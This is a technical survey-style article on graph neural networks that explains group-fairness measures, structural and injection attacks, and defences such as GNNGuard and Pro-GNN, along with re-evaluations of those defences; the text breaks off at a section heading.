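# Robustness and group fairness together in graph neural networks

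## Graph neural networks, group fairness and attacks

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as people and their friendships, papers and their citations, or bank clients and the similarities between their accounts. The items are called nodes, and the connections are called links or edges. Each node has a list of features, such as a person's age and hobbies, and a GNN predicts something about the node from its own features and those of the nodes linked to it. Most research concerns node classification, in which the classes of some nodes are known and the model predicts the rest. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which is still the usual starting point. They tested it on citation networks with only 20 labelled documents per class,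 and relied on the citations to make up for the missing labels.

A graph neural network that rates people, such as borrowers or job applicants, can give one gender or region better outcomes than another, and someone with an interest in the result can tamper with the graph that links these people. For some years researchers mostly treated these as separate problems and designed defences against tampering to keep accuracy high. *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Hussain, Cao and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who adds a modest number of well-chosen links can make predictions much less equal between groups without a significant drop in accuracy.

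### Message passing

A GNN works by message passing, which updates a representation of every node once per layer. The representation is a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, write each update as two operations. An aggregate step collects the current representations of a node's neighbours, and a combine step merges the result with the node's own representation. After $k$ layers, a node's representation reflects everything within $k$ links of it.

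In the GCN the two operations collapse into one formula:

$$H' = \sigma(S\,H\,W), \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}$$

The matrix $H$ holds the representations that enter a layer, with one row per node, and $H'$ holds those that leave it. For the first layer, $H$ contains the node features. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and $\tilde{A}$ adds a link from each node to itself, so that its own representation enters the sum. $d_i$ is node $i$'s number of links, including the self-link, and $S$ is $\tilde{A}$ scaled by these counts. $W$ is a weight matrix learned separately for each layer, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers and turned the output of the second into class probabilities.

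For a single node this is a weighted sum. Node $i$ receives the representation of each neighbour $j$ multiplied by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, and its own multiplied by $1/d_i$. In an example with three nodes in a row, node 1 is linked to node 2 and node 2 to node 3. Each node has one feature, equal to 1 for node 1 and 0 for the other two, and the trained weights all equal 1. The link counts, including each node's link to itself, are 2, 3 and 2.

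| Node | Feature | After one layer | After two layers | After one layer, with a link 1–3 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

After one layer, node 1 keeps half of its own value, node 2 receives $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$ from it, and node 3 receives nothing. The second layer passes some of node 2's value to node 3. The last column shows a small attack that adds one link. Every node then has three links, every weight is one third, and all three nodes end up with the same value. The representations no longer distinguish node 1, although the attack changed no features. Node 2's value also changes, from 0.41 to 0.33, although its own links stay the same.

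### Two measures of group fairness

A sensitive attribute is a property such as gender, race, age band or region that divides the nodes into groups which a decision ought to treat equally. Nearly all the studies use two groups, $s=0$ and $s=1$, and two classes, with $y$ for a node's true class and $\hat{y}$ for the predicted one. Class 1 is usually the favourable outcome, such as a good credit rating. Dai and Wang score a model with two gaps, both of which they compute on test nodes. The statistical parity gap compares the rates $r_0$ and $r_1$ at which the two groups receive the favourable prediction:

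$$\Delta_{SP} = |r_0 - r_1|, \qquad r_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g)$$

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among true members of the class only, with rates $t_0$ and $t_1$, so for credit it compares how often the model recognises good payers in each group:

$$\Delta_{EO} = |t_0 - t_1|, \qquad t_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, s=g)$$

For both gaps, zero means equal treatment, but the two can disagree. As Hussain and colleagues point out, a model that makes no mistakes has a ΔEO of zero, but its ΔSP equals the difference between the groups' true rates. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other are good payers, a perfect model has a ΔSP of 20 points, and lowering it means accepting some errors. A model that gives everybody the same answer has zero on both gaps but is useless, so neither gap means much without the model's accuracy.

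Accuracy also means little without the fairness gaps. Suppose two groups of 100 people each contain 50 true members of the favourable class. Model A wrongly accepts 10 people (false positives) and wrongly rejects 10 (false negatives) in each group. Model B wrongly accepts 20 people in group 0, wrongly rejects 20 in group 1, and makes no other errors.

| | Model A, group 0 | Model A, group 1 | Model B, group 0 | Model B, group 1 |
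|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly accepted | 40 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Wrongly accepted | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Accepted in all | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| True members recognised | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct predictions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Each model makes 40 errors in 200 predictions, so each is 80% accurate. Model A has a ΔSP and ΔEO of 0. Model B has a ΔSP of 40 points (70% against 30%) and a ΔEO of 40 points (100% against 60%). Overall accuracy does not show this difference, and neither does accuracy by group, because Model B is 80% accurate in both groups even though its errors favour one group and disadvantage the other.

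Hussain and colleagues give the algebra behind this. They keep the sign of the parity gap, so that it also indicates which group is ahead, and rewrite it in terms of errors:

$$SPD = \frac{FP_0 - FN_0}{n_0} - \frac{FP_1 - FN_1}{n_1} + \left(\frac{m_0}{n_0} - \frac{m_1}{n_1}\right)$$

$FP$ and $FN$ are the false positives and false negatives in each group, $n$ is the group's size and $m$ is its number of true members of class 1. The bracketed term is the difference already in the data, which is zero in the example. For Model B the remaining terms add up to 20/100 + 20/100, or 40 points. Accuracy depends on false positives *plus* false negatives, while the parity gap depends on false positives *minus* false negatives in each group. If the groups have equal sizes and equal true rates, the gap can therefore reach twice the error rate, which is 40 points at 80% accuracy and still 10 points at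 95%. An attacker can make predictions unequal by changing which nodes the model misclassifies, without causing more errors.

### Why averaging over neighbours can track the group

In social networks people tend to link to others like themselves. A node's sensitive homophily is the share of its neighbours that belong to its own sensitive group. For a whole graph, researchers usually report the share of links that join two nodes of the same group. In Pokec-z, a sample of a Slovak social network with region as the sensitive attribute, Dai and Wang counted 842,961 links within a region and 39,804 between regions, so about 95% of links are within a region. The share expected from random linking depends on group sizes, and is about 54% in Pokec-z, where the larger group outnumbers the smaller by 1.84 to 1. Sorting is much weaker in a small network of NBA basketball players, where the attribute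 is US or overseas nationality and about 73% of links are within a group, against roughly 61% expected at random.

The harm is usually attributed to message passing, each layer of which makes a node more like its neighbours. If nearly all of a node's neighbours belong to its own group, the group's members develop similar representations, and a classifier trained on those representations also picks up group membership. Dai and Wang tested this by comparing a GCN with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses a node's features but not its links. On Pokec-z the GCN was more accurate, 70.2% against 65.3%, but its ΔSP was 9.9 points against 3.8 and its ΔEO 9.1 against 2.2. On Pokec-n ΔSP rose from 3.3 with the MLP to 9.6 with the GCN. On the NBA graph ΔEO nearly tripled, but ΔSP rose only from 6.0 to 7.9, a difference only slightly larger than the spread over five runs.

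Some of the bias seems to come from the graph itself, not only from averaging. In the same table, an MLP received a numerical summary of each node's position in the graph as extra features. Although it does no message passing, its ΔSP was 6.9 on Pokec-z and 8.7 on Pokec-n, the latter close to the GCN's.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, worked out when averaging makes things worse, and their answer corrects the short account. Averaging has two effects on the groups. Some neighbours come from the other group, so the two group means move closer together, which helps. But the average of many values varies less than a single value, so each group also bunches more tightly around its mean, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. For random graphs with normally distributed features they prove that bias increases if

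$$(\nu_1 - \nu_2)^2 \cdot \min\{\zeta_1, \zeta_2\} > 1$$

where $\nu_1 - \nu_2$ is the factor by which the distance between the group means shrinks and $\zeta_1, \zeta_2$ are, roughly, the number of nodes that a member of each group averages over. With two groups of equal size and homophily $\epsilon$, the shrinking factor is close to $2\epsilon - 1$. Let every node average over 20 others. At 95% homophily the left side is $0.9^2 \times 20 = 16.2$, far above the threshold. At 55% it is $0.1^2 \times 20 = 0.2$, and the theorem no longer predicts an increase. The crossover lies near 61%. Because the number of neighbours enters directly, dense graphs meet the condition more easily than sparse ones.

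Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) derived a similar factor in a different way in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*. Their upper bound on the distance between the two groups' representations is proportional to $2\chi - 1$, where $\chi$ is the network's homophily, so a more mixed neighbourhood brings the groups' representations closer together. However, links across groups don't always make a model fairer. Hussain and colleagues widened the parity gap by adding links between nodes that differed in both group and class.

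### Kinds of attack

An accuracy attack, which many papers call a utility attack, aims to cause as many wrong predictions as possible. A fairness attack aims to widen ΔSP or ΔEO, usually while keeping accuracy nearly unchanged to avoid detection. Either kind can target different parts of the data. A structural attack adds or removes links, as in the last column of the three-node table. A feature attack changes the values that describe existing nodes. Node injection adds new nodes, with features and links chosen by the attacker, but leaves existing nodes and the links between them unchanged. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your Models Still Fair?*, argue that injection is the more realistic threat in a social network because an outsider can rarely edit the relationship between two real users but can easily create many fake accounts.

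Timing matters as much. In an evasion attack the model is finished and the attacker changes the data it reads when it makes predictions. In a poisoning attack the attacker changes the data before training, and the model itself comes out different. Luo and colleagues write poisoning as one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{G'} \; F(f_{\theta^*}(G')) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \; M(f_{\theta}(G'))$$

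$G'$ is the tampered graph, $F$ measures unfairness and $M$ measures accuracy. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training run, which maximizes the model's accuracy on $G'$. The attacker looks for the graph on which this training produces the least fair model. Evaluating each candidate change exactly requires retraining the model, which takes so much compute that attackers use approximations.

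The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change, on the assumption that larger changes would attract attention. Papers define it in different units. Hussain and colleagues allow a fraction of the graph's existing number of links. *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which studies evasion, separately limits the number of links flipped and the total size of the feature changes, and confines both to a designated set of vulnerable nodes. Luo and colleagues cap the number of injected nodes and the number of links each may have. Their main budget of 1% is a share of the *labelled* nodes. On Pokec-z, which has 67,796 nodes, it comes to 102 new nodes with 50 links each. These 5,100 new links equal about 0.8% of the links in their copy of the graph. Because the same percentage can allow very different amounts of change in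 different papers, comparing attacks fairly requires converting their budgets to the same unit.

Attacks differ, finally, in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has complete access to the victim model, the one under attack. A gray-box attacker has the training data but not the model's design or parameters, and a black-box attacker has even less. Gray-box attackers therefore train a surrogate model, typically a two-layer GCN, to stand in for the victim and use it to plan the changes. The attack works to the extent that changes that mislead the surrogate also mislead the victim. Hussain and colleagues use the surrogate only to guess the classes of nodes whose labels the attacker cannot see.

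Both of these fairness attacks are called gray-box, but they assume the attacker knows the sensitive attribute of every node. Dai and Wang, discussing the shortage of such data for people building fair models, cite a finding that only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their full profiles public. An outside attacker would face the same shortage. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. These results probably show what an insider, or someone who can guess everyone's group well, could do.

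An attacker who also knows the defence can design an attack against it, called an adaptive attack. Dong and colleagues observe that new attacks keep defeating defences supported only by experiments. They propose a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a stated property of the output. They prove theirs against a white-box attacker, which is the hardest case, so the proof also covers every attacker who knows less and keeps to the same budget.

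### The graphs used in the experiments

Studies in this area often use the same few graphs. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe five of them in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, and Luo and colleagues describe DBLP, a network of computer-science authors. The age and race groupings come from *MAPPING* (2024), a paper on debiasing GNNs.

| Graph | Nodes | What a link stands for | Sensitive attribute | Class to predict |
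|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,796 users | One user follows another | Region | Working field |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users | One user follows another | Region | Working field |
| DBLP | 20,111 authors | A joint publication | Gender | Research area |
| German Credit | 1,000 bank clients | Similar credit accounts | Gender | Good or bad credit risk |
| Recidivism (also "Bail") | 18,876 defendants | Similar criminal records and demographics | Race (Black or white) | Bail or no bail |
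| Credit Defaulter (also "Credit") | 30,000 card holders | Similar spending and payment patterns | Age (up to 25, or over 25) | Default or no default |

The links in the last three graphs, unlike those in the first three, were computed from similarity by the makers of the dataset. Qian, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, call these graphs semi-synthetic. They ran an MLP alongside the GNNs and found that the GCN did about as well as the MLP on accuracy and related scores, which raises the question of what the links contribute. The computed links also make structural attacks on these graphs hard to interpret. A person could add a friendship in Pokec, but adding a link between two bank clients with dissimilar accounts would require interfering with the operator's computation or changing the records behind it.

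Another weakness of German Credit is that most models tried on it in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) collapse to the most common class. FairGNN, Dai and Wang's fairness-aware GNN, has an accuracy of 71.2% there, and a GAT (a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour) has 28.8%. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if FairGNN put every client in the majority class and the GAT put every client in the minority class. A model that predicts the same class for everyone has a ΔSP of zero, so a perfect fairness score on German Credit is not evidence of fairness until one has checked that the model distinguishes between clients.

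Datasets with the same name can also contain different graphs. Credit Defaulter has 200,526 links in the benchmark of Dong and colleagues and 1,436,858 in *MAPPING*, so an attack limited to 1% of the links would be about seven times as large on the second version. The fairness gap before any attack also varies between studies. For an ordinary GCN on untampered Pokec-n, ΔSP is 9.6 points in Dai and Wang, 14.7 in the 2024 benchmark and 0.88 in Luo and colleagues. Different training sets may explain part of this, since Dai and Wang trained on 500 labelled users and Luo and colleagues on half of 8,797. The spread is as large as the effect of many attacks, so before-and-after figures can support a conclusion about an attack only if they come from the same study.

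## Defences built and scored for accuracy, since 2018

Research on tampering with graphs began with attacks on accuracy. In 2018 Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann published Nettack, which makes a GNN misclassify one chosen node. In 2019 Zügner and Günnemann published Metattack, which lowers a model's accuracy across the whole graph. Several later defences rely on the observation that the links these attacks add look different from ordinary links. They filter links using a property that separates the two, such as how similar the linked nodes are. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 published defences and found almost no tests against an attacker who knew about the defence.

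### Nettack and Metattack

Nettack has to predict cheaply what each possible change would do to the target node. Its surrogate model is a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function, so both layers reduce to one product:

$$Z = S^2 X W$$

$X$ holds the node features, $S$ is the scaled link matrix from the GCN formula, $W$ is a single weight matrix and $Z$ holds every node's score for every class. The attacker trains this model once on the untampered graph and then keeps $W$ fixed. For a target node $v$ with true class $c$, the attacker looks for the change to the graph that maximises

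$$\max_{k \neq c} Z_{vk} - Z_{vc}$$

which is the lead of the best wrong class over the right one. The same quantity with its sign reversed is the node's classification margin, and the prediction flips when the margin falls below zero. Nettack proceeds greedily. It scores every permitted change of one link or one feature, makes the most damaging one, and repeats until the budget runs out.

A node with few links is easier to attack, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a layer averages a node's own value and its neighbours' values with equal weights, and positive values favour the right class. The target has a value of 0.5, its genuine neighbours have a value of 1 each, and the attacker links it to nodes with a value of −1. If the target has one genuine neighbour, the sum starts at 1.5 and two added links push it below zero. If it has ten, the sum starts at 10.5 and the attacker needs eleven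 links. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on three citation graphs in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. Seven attacks on undefended models flipped only 5% to 28% of the predictions for nodes with many links, while nodes with few links remained easy targets.

As a poisoning attack, Metattack cannot afford to retrain the model for every candidate change. Cora, a citation graph with 2,708 papers, has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes that the attacker could link or unlink. Zügner and Günnemann instead treat every entry of the link matrix $A$ as a number that can vary continuously, and treat training as a chain of calculations that all depend on $A$. Each training step moves the weights $\theta$ a little against the gradient of the training loss:

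$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \ell_{train}(\theta_t, A)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. After $T$ steps the attacker's loss depends on $A$ in two ways, and the chain rule gives both:

$$\frac{d\,\ell_{atk}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \ell_{atk}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \ell_{atk}}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

The first term is the direct effect of a link on the messages that nodes receive, which is all an evasion attacker needs. The second term is the link's effect through the weights, and computing it requires differentiating back through every training step. Their sum is called the meta-gradient. Metattack flips the link whose meta-gradient predicts the most damage, recomputes the meta-gradient on the changed graph, and repeats. Changing 5% of Cora's 5,069 links takes about 250 rounds, each with a training run, which confines the method to small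 graphs.

In *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) used Metattack to change up to 25% of a graph's links. The accuracy of an undefended GCN fell from 83.7% to 53.1% on Cora, and from 85.7% to 46.1% on Pubmed, a larger citation graph. Few real attackers, though, could change a quarter of a network's links.

### The defences and what each assumes about tampered links

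Jaccard-GCN, from 2019, deletes links between nodes with low Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two nodes share divided by the number that either has, and then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. For example, if two linked papers each contain 20 words from the vocabulary and share four, their similarity is 4/36, or 0.11. If they share only one, it is 1/39, or 0.03. A threshold of 0.05 would keep the first link and delete the second. The method relies on the assumption that attackers link dissimilar nodes while genuine links join similar ones. It cannot help on graphs without node features, and it also deletes genuine links between dissimilar nodes, such as two people with little in common.

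SVD-GCN (2020) ignores features and looks at the link matrix as a whole. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of patterns, each with a strength:

$$A = \sum_k \mu_k \, u_k v_k^\top$$

The defence trains on a low-rank approximation of the graph, which keeps only the $r$ strongest patterns. A tightly knit community produces a strong pattern, whereas a stray link between two communities contributes mostly to weak ones. The defence's designers had observed that Nettack mainly disturbs the weak patterns, so the defence relies on tampered links being scattered and not fitting the graph's large-scale structure. The approximation has a value for every pair of nodes, which for Cora means 7.3 million numbers instead of about 10,000 nonzero entries, so the method soon becomes impractical as graphs grow.

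RobustGCN (2019) changes the model, not the graph. It represents each node by a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for every feature, and passes both through the layers. Each layer multiplies the means by $e^{-\gamma V}$, where $V$ is the variance and $\gamma$ a constant, so uncertain values count for less. The method relies on tampering producing high variance, but nothing in the training forces this.

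GNNGuard (2020) shares Jaccard-GCN's assumption but applies it inside the model. In every layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of linked nodes, cuts links below a threshold, weights the rest by similarity, and smooths the weights from one layer to the next. Cosine similarity lets it handle numerical features, and because it recomputes similarity in every layer, a link that looked acceptable in the raw data can still be cut or given less weight later.

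Pro-GNN (2020) learns a cleaned link matrix $P$ together with the model's weights $\theta$. It minimises

$$\ell_{train}(\theta, P) + \beta_1 \|P - A\|_F^2 + \frac{\beta_2}{2} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \left\| \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right\|^2 + \beta_3 \|P\|_* + \beta_4 \|P\|_1$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second, a sum of squared differences, keeps $P$ close to the graph the defender received. The third penalises links between nodes whose features $x_i$ and $x_j$ differ, after scaling each node's features according to its number of links. The fourth is the sum of the singular values of $P$, which pushes the matrix towards low rank, and the last is the sum of its absolute entries, which pushes it towards few links. Training alternates between updating $\theta$ and $P$. To update $P$, the algorithm takes a gradient step on the first three terms, shrinks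 the singular values, shrinks the entries, and finally limits every entry to the range from 0 to 1. Pro-GNN thus combines the assumptions of Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN and adds sparsity. It is also slow, and on Pubmed, Jia and colleagues measured 7,340 seconds for Pro-GNN and 2.3 seconds for a plain GCN.

Median aggregation needs no assumptions about what tampered links look like, as long as they are a minority. In a GCN, a single extreme value can distort the weighted mean. If a node has a value of 0.5, three genuine neighbours with a value of 1 and one hostile neighbour with a value of −10, the mean is −1.3 but the median is still 1. Soft-Median-GDC (2021) uses a smooth approximation of the median because gradient-based training needs one. The protection fails once hostile neighbours outnumber the honest values, which include the node's own, so three added links are enough to defeat it for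 a node with a single genuine link.

Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns. The defender looks for the weights that do best on the worst graph within a budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \; \ell(f_\theta(A', X), y)$$

where $\Phi(A)$ is the set of all graphs that the attacker could reach from $A$. This assumes that the attacks used in training resemble the later ones, and that $A$ itself is trustworthy. Under poisoning the second assumption fails, since the defender would be making the model stable around a graph that the attacker has already changed. Adversarial training therefore suits evasion, and that is the setting in which Zheng, Zou and colleagues, in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, used it. Most earlier work had only altered existing graphs during training, and they found that injecting hostile nodes works too.

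Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and the smoothness term of Pro-GNN all depend on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike, and not every graph has it. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GJDNet*, compared attacks on graphs with and without homophily. They found that attackers add links between unlike nodes where neighbours are alike, and between similar nodes where neighbours differ. On graphs without homophily, a filter that deletes links between dissimilar nodes would therefore keep the hostile links and delete the genuine ones.

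Jia and colleagues ran five of these methods on Cora under the two attacks. The Nettack column covers only target nodes with more than ten links.

| Accuracy on Cora (%) | No attack | Nettack | Metattack, 25% of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 83.7 | 57.8 | 53.1 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 82.7 | 76.7 | 75.3 |
| SVD-GCN | 78.2 | 74.7 | 61.9 |
| RobustGCN | 82.9 | 59.0 | 51.4 |
| GNNGuard | 78.9 | 62.7 | 70.8 |
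| Pro-GNN | 85.2 | 69.7 | 63.4 |

Jaccard-GCN, the simplest of the five, does best under both attacks. RobustGCN barely improves accuracy. SVD-GCN and GNNGuard lose about five points of accuracy when there is no attack. Jia and colleagues' own method, which deletes the links whose removal would most change a measure of the graph's complexity, reaches 82.2% and 83.0% under the two attacks. Neither attack is adapted to the defence, which is a major limitation of these results.

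### How accuracy became the only score

The usual definition of an attack determines what counts as damage. Zheng and colleagues define the attacker's aim as changing as many predictions as possible within limits on links and features, while Mujkanovic and colleagues define it as maximising a classification loss. Both definitions, like the accuracy score in the two-group example, count every wrong prediction in the same way, whoever it concerns, so a defence that minimises this damage also takes no account of whom the errors affect.

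The test graphs reinforced the focus on accuracy, because they could not be used to check whether a defence protects men and women equally. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks whose nodes are documents, which have no gender or age. When Zheng and colleagues assembled larger graphs for a benchmark in 2021, they recorded the number of nodes, links, features and classes in each graph and the range of its feature values, but no sensitive attribute. Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark used six graphs, mostly citation networks. Neither benchmark includes any of the six graphs that fairness researchers use, such as Pokec and Credit Defaulter.

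The rankings then turned accuracy into a target. Zheng and colleagues score each defence in three ways, by its average accuracy over all attacks, by its average over the three most effective attacks, and by a weighted average that sorts the results from worst to best and gives the $i$-th the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1/i^2}{\sum_j 1/j^2}$$

They score attacks in three corresponding ways, so all six measures are accuracies. The public leaderboard for their largest graph, a network of 659,574 academic papers, lists six results per defence, five under different attacks and one without an attack, so the worst result makes up 67% of the weighted score. This weighting sensibly rewards defences that hold up under their worst attack, but it doesn't account for a defence's worst accuracy on any group of people.

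On that leaderboard, a GAT with adversarial training came first with a weighted accuracy of 67.7%, and the same model without it scored 59.4%. The strongest attack, which injects new nodes, barely lowered the trained version's accuracy but reduced the plain one's from 68.0% to 56.6%. Across the benchmark, adversarial training and layer normalisation, a standard technique that rescales each node's representation, beat the dedicated defences. GNNGuard and SVD-GCN calculate with a matrix that has an entry for every pair of nodes, so neither could run on the largest graphs.

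Zheng and colleagues broke the results down by the number of links a node has and found that the damage was very uneven. They set aside the 5% of nodes with the fewest links and the 5% with the most, split the rest into three equal parts, and drew test nodes from each. The strongest attack cut the plain GAT's accuracy from 59.9% to 42.4% in the part with the fewest links, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% in the part with the most. If one demographic group has fewer links than another, an attack aimed only at accuracy could therefore hurt that group more, and the benchmark's overall score would not show it.

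Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, published in May 2026, uses more than 453,000 training runs and corrects many faults of earlier comparisons. It measures the misclassification rate, the share of target nodes whose correct prediction the attack flips. For each run, Ngo and colleagues chose 50 targets: ten with the most links, ten with the fewest, ten with the highest margins, ten with the lowest, and ten at random. This selection accounts carefully for the structure of the graph but not for membership of a social group.

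New defences follow the same convention. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) reports clean accuracy, from training and testing on correct labels, and robust accuracy, from training on labels an attacker has changed and testing on correct ones. The method defends against tampered labels, not tampered links. During training, it changes the labels of nodes that disagree with their neighbours. In one run on Cora ML, a version of Cora, it restored ten of the 28 labels an attacker had corrupted, changed seven to another wrong class, and also changed 13 labels that had been correct. Accuracy rose by 12 points, so the trade was clearly worthwhile on that measure, but the score doesn't show whose correct labels were overwritten, which would matter in a network of people.

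### Attacks designed against the defences

In a study first presented in 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted the 49 defences by strategy and selected seven before running any experiments, usually the most cited of each kind. They chose Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, RobustGCN, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN, Soft-Median-GDC and GRAND, which is trained to make consistent predictions when features are randomly altered. They left out adversarial training. Their white-box attacker knows both the model and the defence, and may change a fixed number of links.

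Against a filter such as Jaccard-GCN the adaptation is simple, since the attacker considers only links that the filter will let through. SVD-GCN took more thought. Nettack wastes its budget there on links that the low-rank approximation then erases, and gradients through the decomposition are too unstable to use. Mujkanovic and colleagues noticed that the strongest patterns of a link matrix concentrate on a few nodes, and that a change involving those nodes survives the approximation. They therefore replaced the approximation, written LRA, with a stand-in that has usable gradients:

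$$\text{LRA}(A + \delta) \approx \text{LRA}(A) + \delta \circ Q$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change, $Q_{ij}$ measures how well a link between $i$ and $j$ fits the strongest patterns, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The stand-in is only for planning. The final test runs the complete, unmodified defence on the tampered graph.

Against Pro-GNN, graphs that the attackers altered using one copy of the model did damage only if the victim began training from the same random starting values. The attackers solved this by planning against several copies with different starting values and picking one at random for each step. They also dropped the computationally heavy low-rank term from the training run they used to compute gradients.

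Mujkanovic and colleagues also improved the loss that the attacker maximises. Most earlier attacks used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Suppose that in a two-class problem the model gives one node's true class a probability of 0.4, and so already misclassifies it, and gives another node's true class 0.6. Lowering the first from 0.4 to 0.01 raises the loss by 3.7 but produces no new error. Lowering the second from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the loss by only 0.4 but flips the prediction. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore use its budget on the first node. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead used losses based on the margin, including one that levels off once a node is well on the wrong side of the decision boundary, which directs the attack at predictions that can still change.

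They also replaced Metattack's greedy search with Meta-PGD, which gives every possible link change a probability. It adjusts all the probabilities at once along the meta-gradient and scales them back whenever the expected number of changes exceeds the budget. It then samples several graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most damaging one. Unlike Metattack, Meta-PGD can undo earlier link changes during the search, and it often did more damage.

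Mujkanovic and colleagues found that on Cora ML all seven defences were less robust than their designers had reported. The attacks could change 5% of the links for evasion and 2.5% for poisoning, while an attack on a single node could make as many changes as the node had links. Several defences did worse than a GCN with no defence. SVD-GCN did worst, with accuracy falling to 24% in one setting and to 9% in another, which is below the accuracy expected from random guessing among the graph's seven classes. They conclude that most of the defences improve only marginally, if at all, on an undefended model.

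An attacker with complete knowledge is a demanding standard, and the study acknowledges that attacks planned without it also matter for security, because real attackers rarely know everything. But any attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, since a better one may exist, and a weak attack sets that limit too high. Showing that a defence stops Nettack does not show that it stops other attacks.

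### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Some of the same defences, especially GNNGuard, did better in later comparisons. Ngo and colleagues found GNNGuard the most effective defence on the three citation graphs. When an attacker could change a single link, Nettack flipped 29.6% of an undefended GCN's predictions on Cora and 6.8% of GNNGuard's. Averaged over the three graphs and seven attacks, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was about 5% under evasion and 6% under poisoning.

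Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for graphs whose nodes carry text. Earlier studies had represented each text by counting its words. With features from RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into numbers, GNNGuard ranked near the top under evasion attacks that changed links. This is plausible because GNNGuard filters links by similarity, so it depends on how well similarity is measured. Lei and colleagues also judged Metattack too weak or too poorly transferable for their main experiments. They point out that when an attack does little damage, the ranking of defences mostly reflects how accurate each model was before the attack.

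These findings do not overturn those of 2022, because the attackers are different. Lei and colleagues' main attacks and nearly all of Ngo and colleagues' were planned on a surrogate model without knowledge of the defence. Ngo and colleagues exclude attacks designed to evade a particular defence. They did aim one general gradient attack directly at the defended models and saw only marginal differences, but this is weak evidence of safety, since Mujkanovic and colleagues had to relax or switch off hard filters to get useful gradients. These results suggest that GNNGuard works well against an attacker who doesn't know it is there. Jia and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation, as none of the attacks they list targets their own pruning rule.

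Some of the progress in attacks also looks doubtful. Ngo and colleagues tested a naive attack that picks nodes by their features and number of links, without gradients or a surrogate model. On the citation graphs, it did more damage than any other attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended models and in 18 of 45 poisoning tests. Results depended on how researchers prepared the target model too. On Cora and Citeseer, tuning the model properly before attacking it generally made it more vulnerable, and one attack's misclassification rate shifted by 15 points on average.

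Lei and colleagues found that protecting a model against tampered links can leave it more exposed to tampered features. When they replaced the text of 40% of the test nodes with text written by a language model, GNNGuard, which is strong against changed links, became markedly vulnerable, while a plain GCN and GAT held up well. This is probably because a node with a false description no longer resembles its genuine neighbours, so GNNGuard cuts the links that could have corrected the error.

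In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of exactly zero under every attack on Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. It had deleted every link in the graph, so false links could not mislead it. The robustness score alone does not show that the model had stopped using the graph.

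## One stability constraint for both fairness and robustness, from 2021

Some researchers defended accuracy against tampering, while others built fairness-aware GNNs to make predictions fairer on untampered graphs. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) proposed a single constraint for both aims in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*. If a model's output barely changes when its input changes slightly, the model should be harder to mislead and less sensitive to a person's gender or race.

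### How fairness-aware GNNs reduce the gaps

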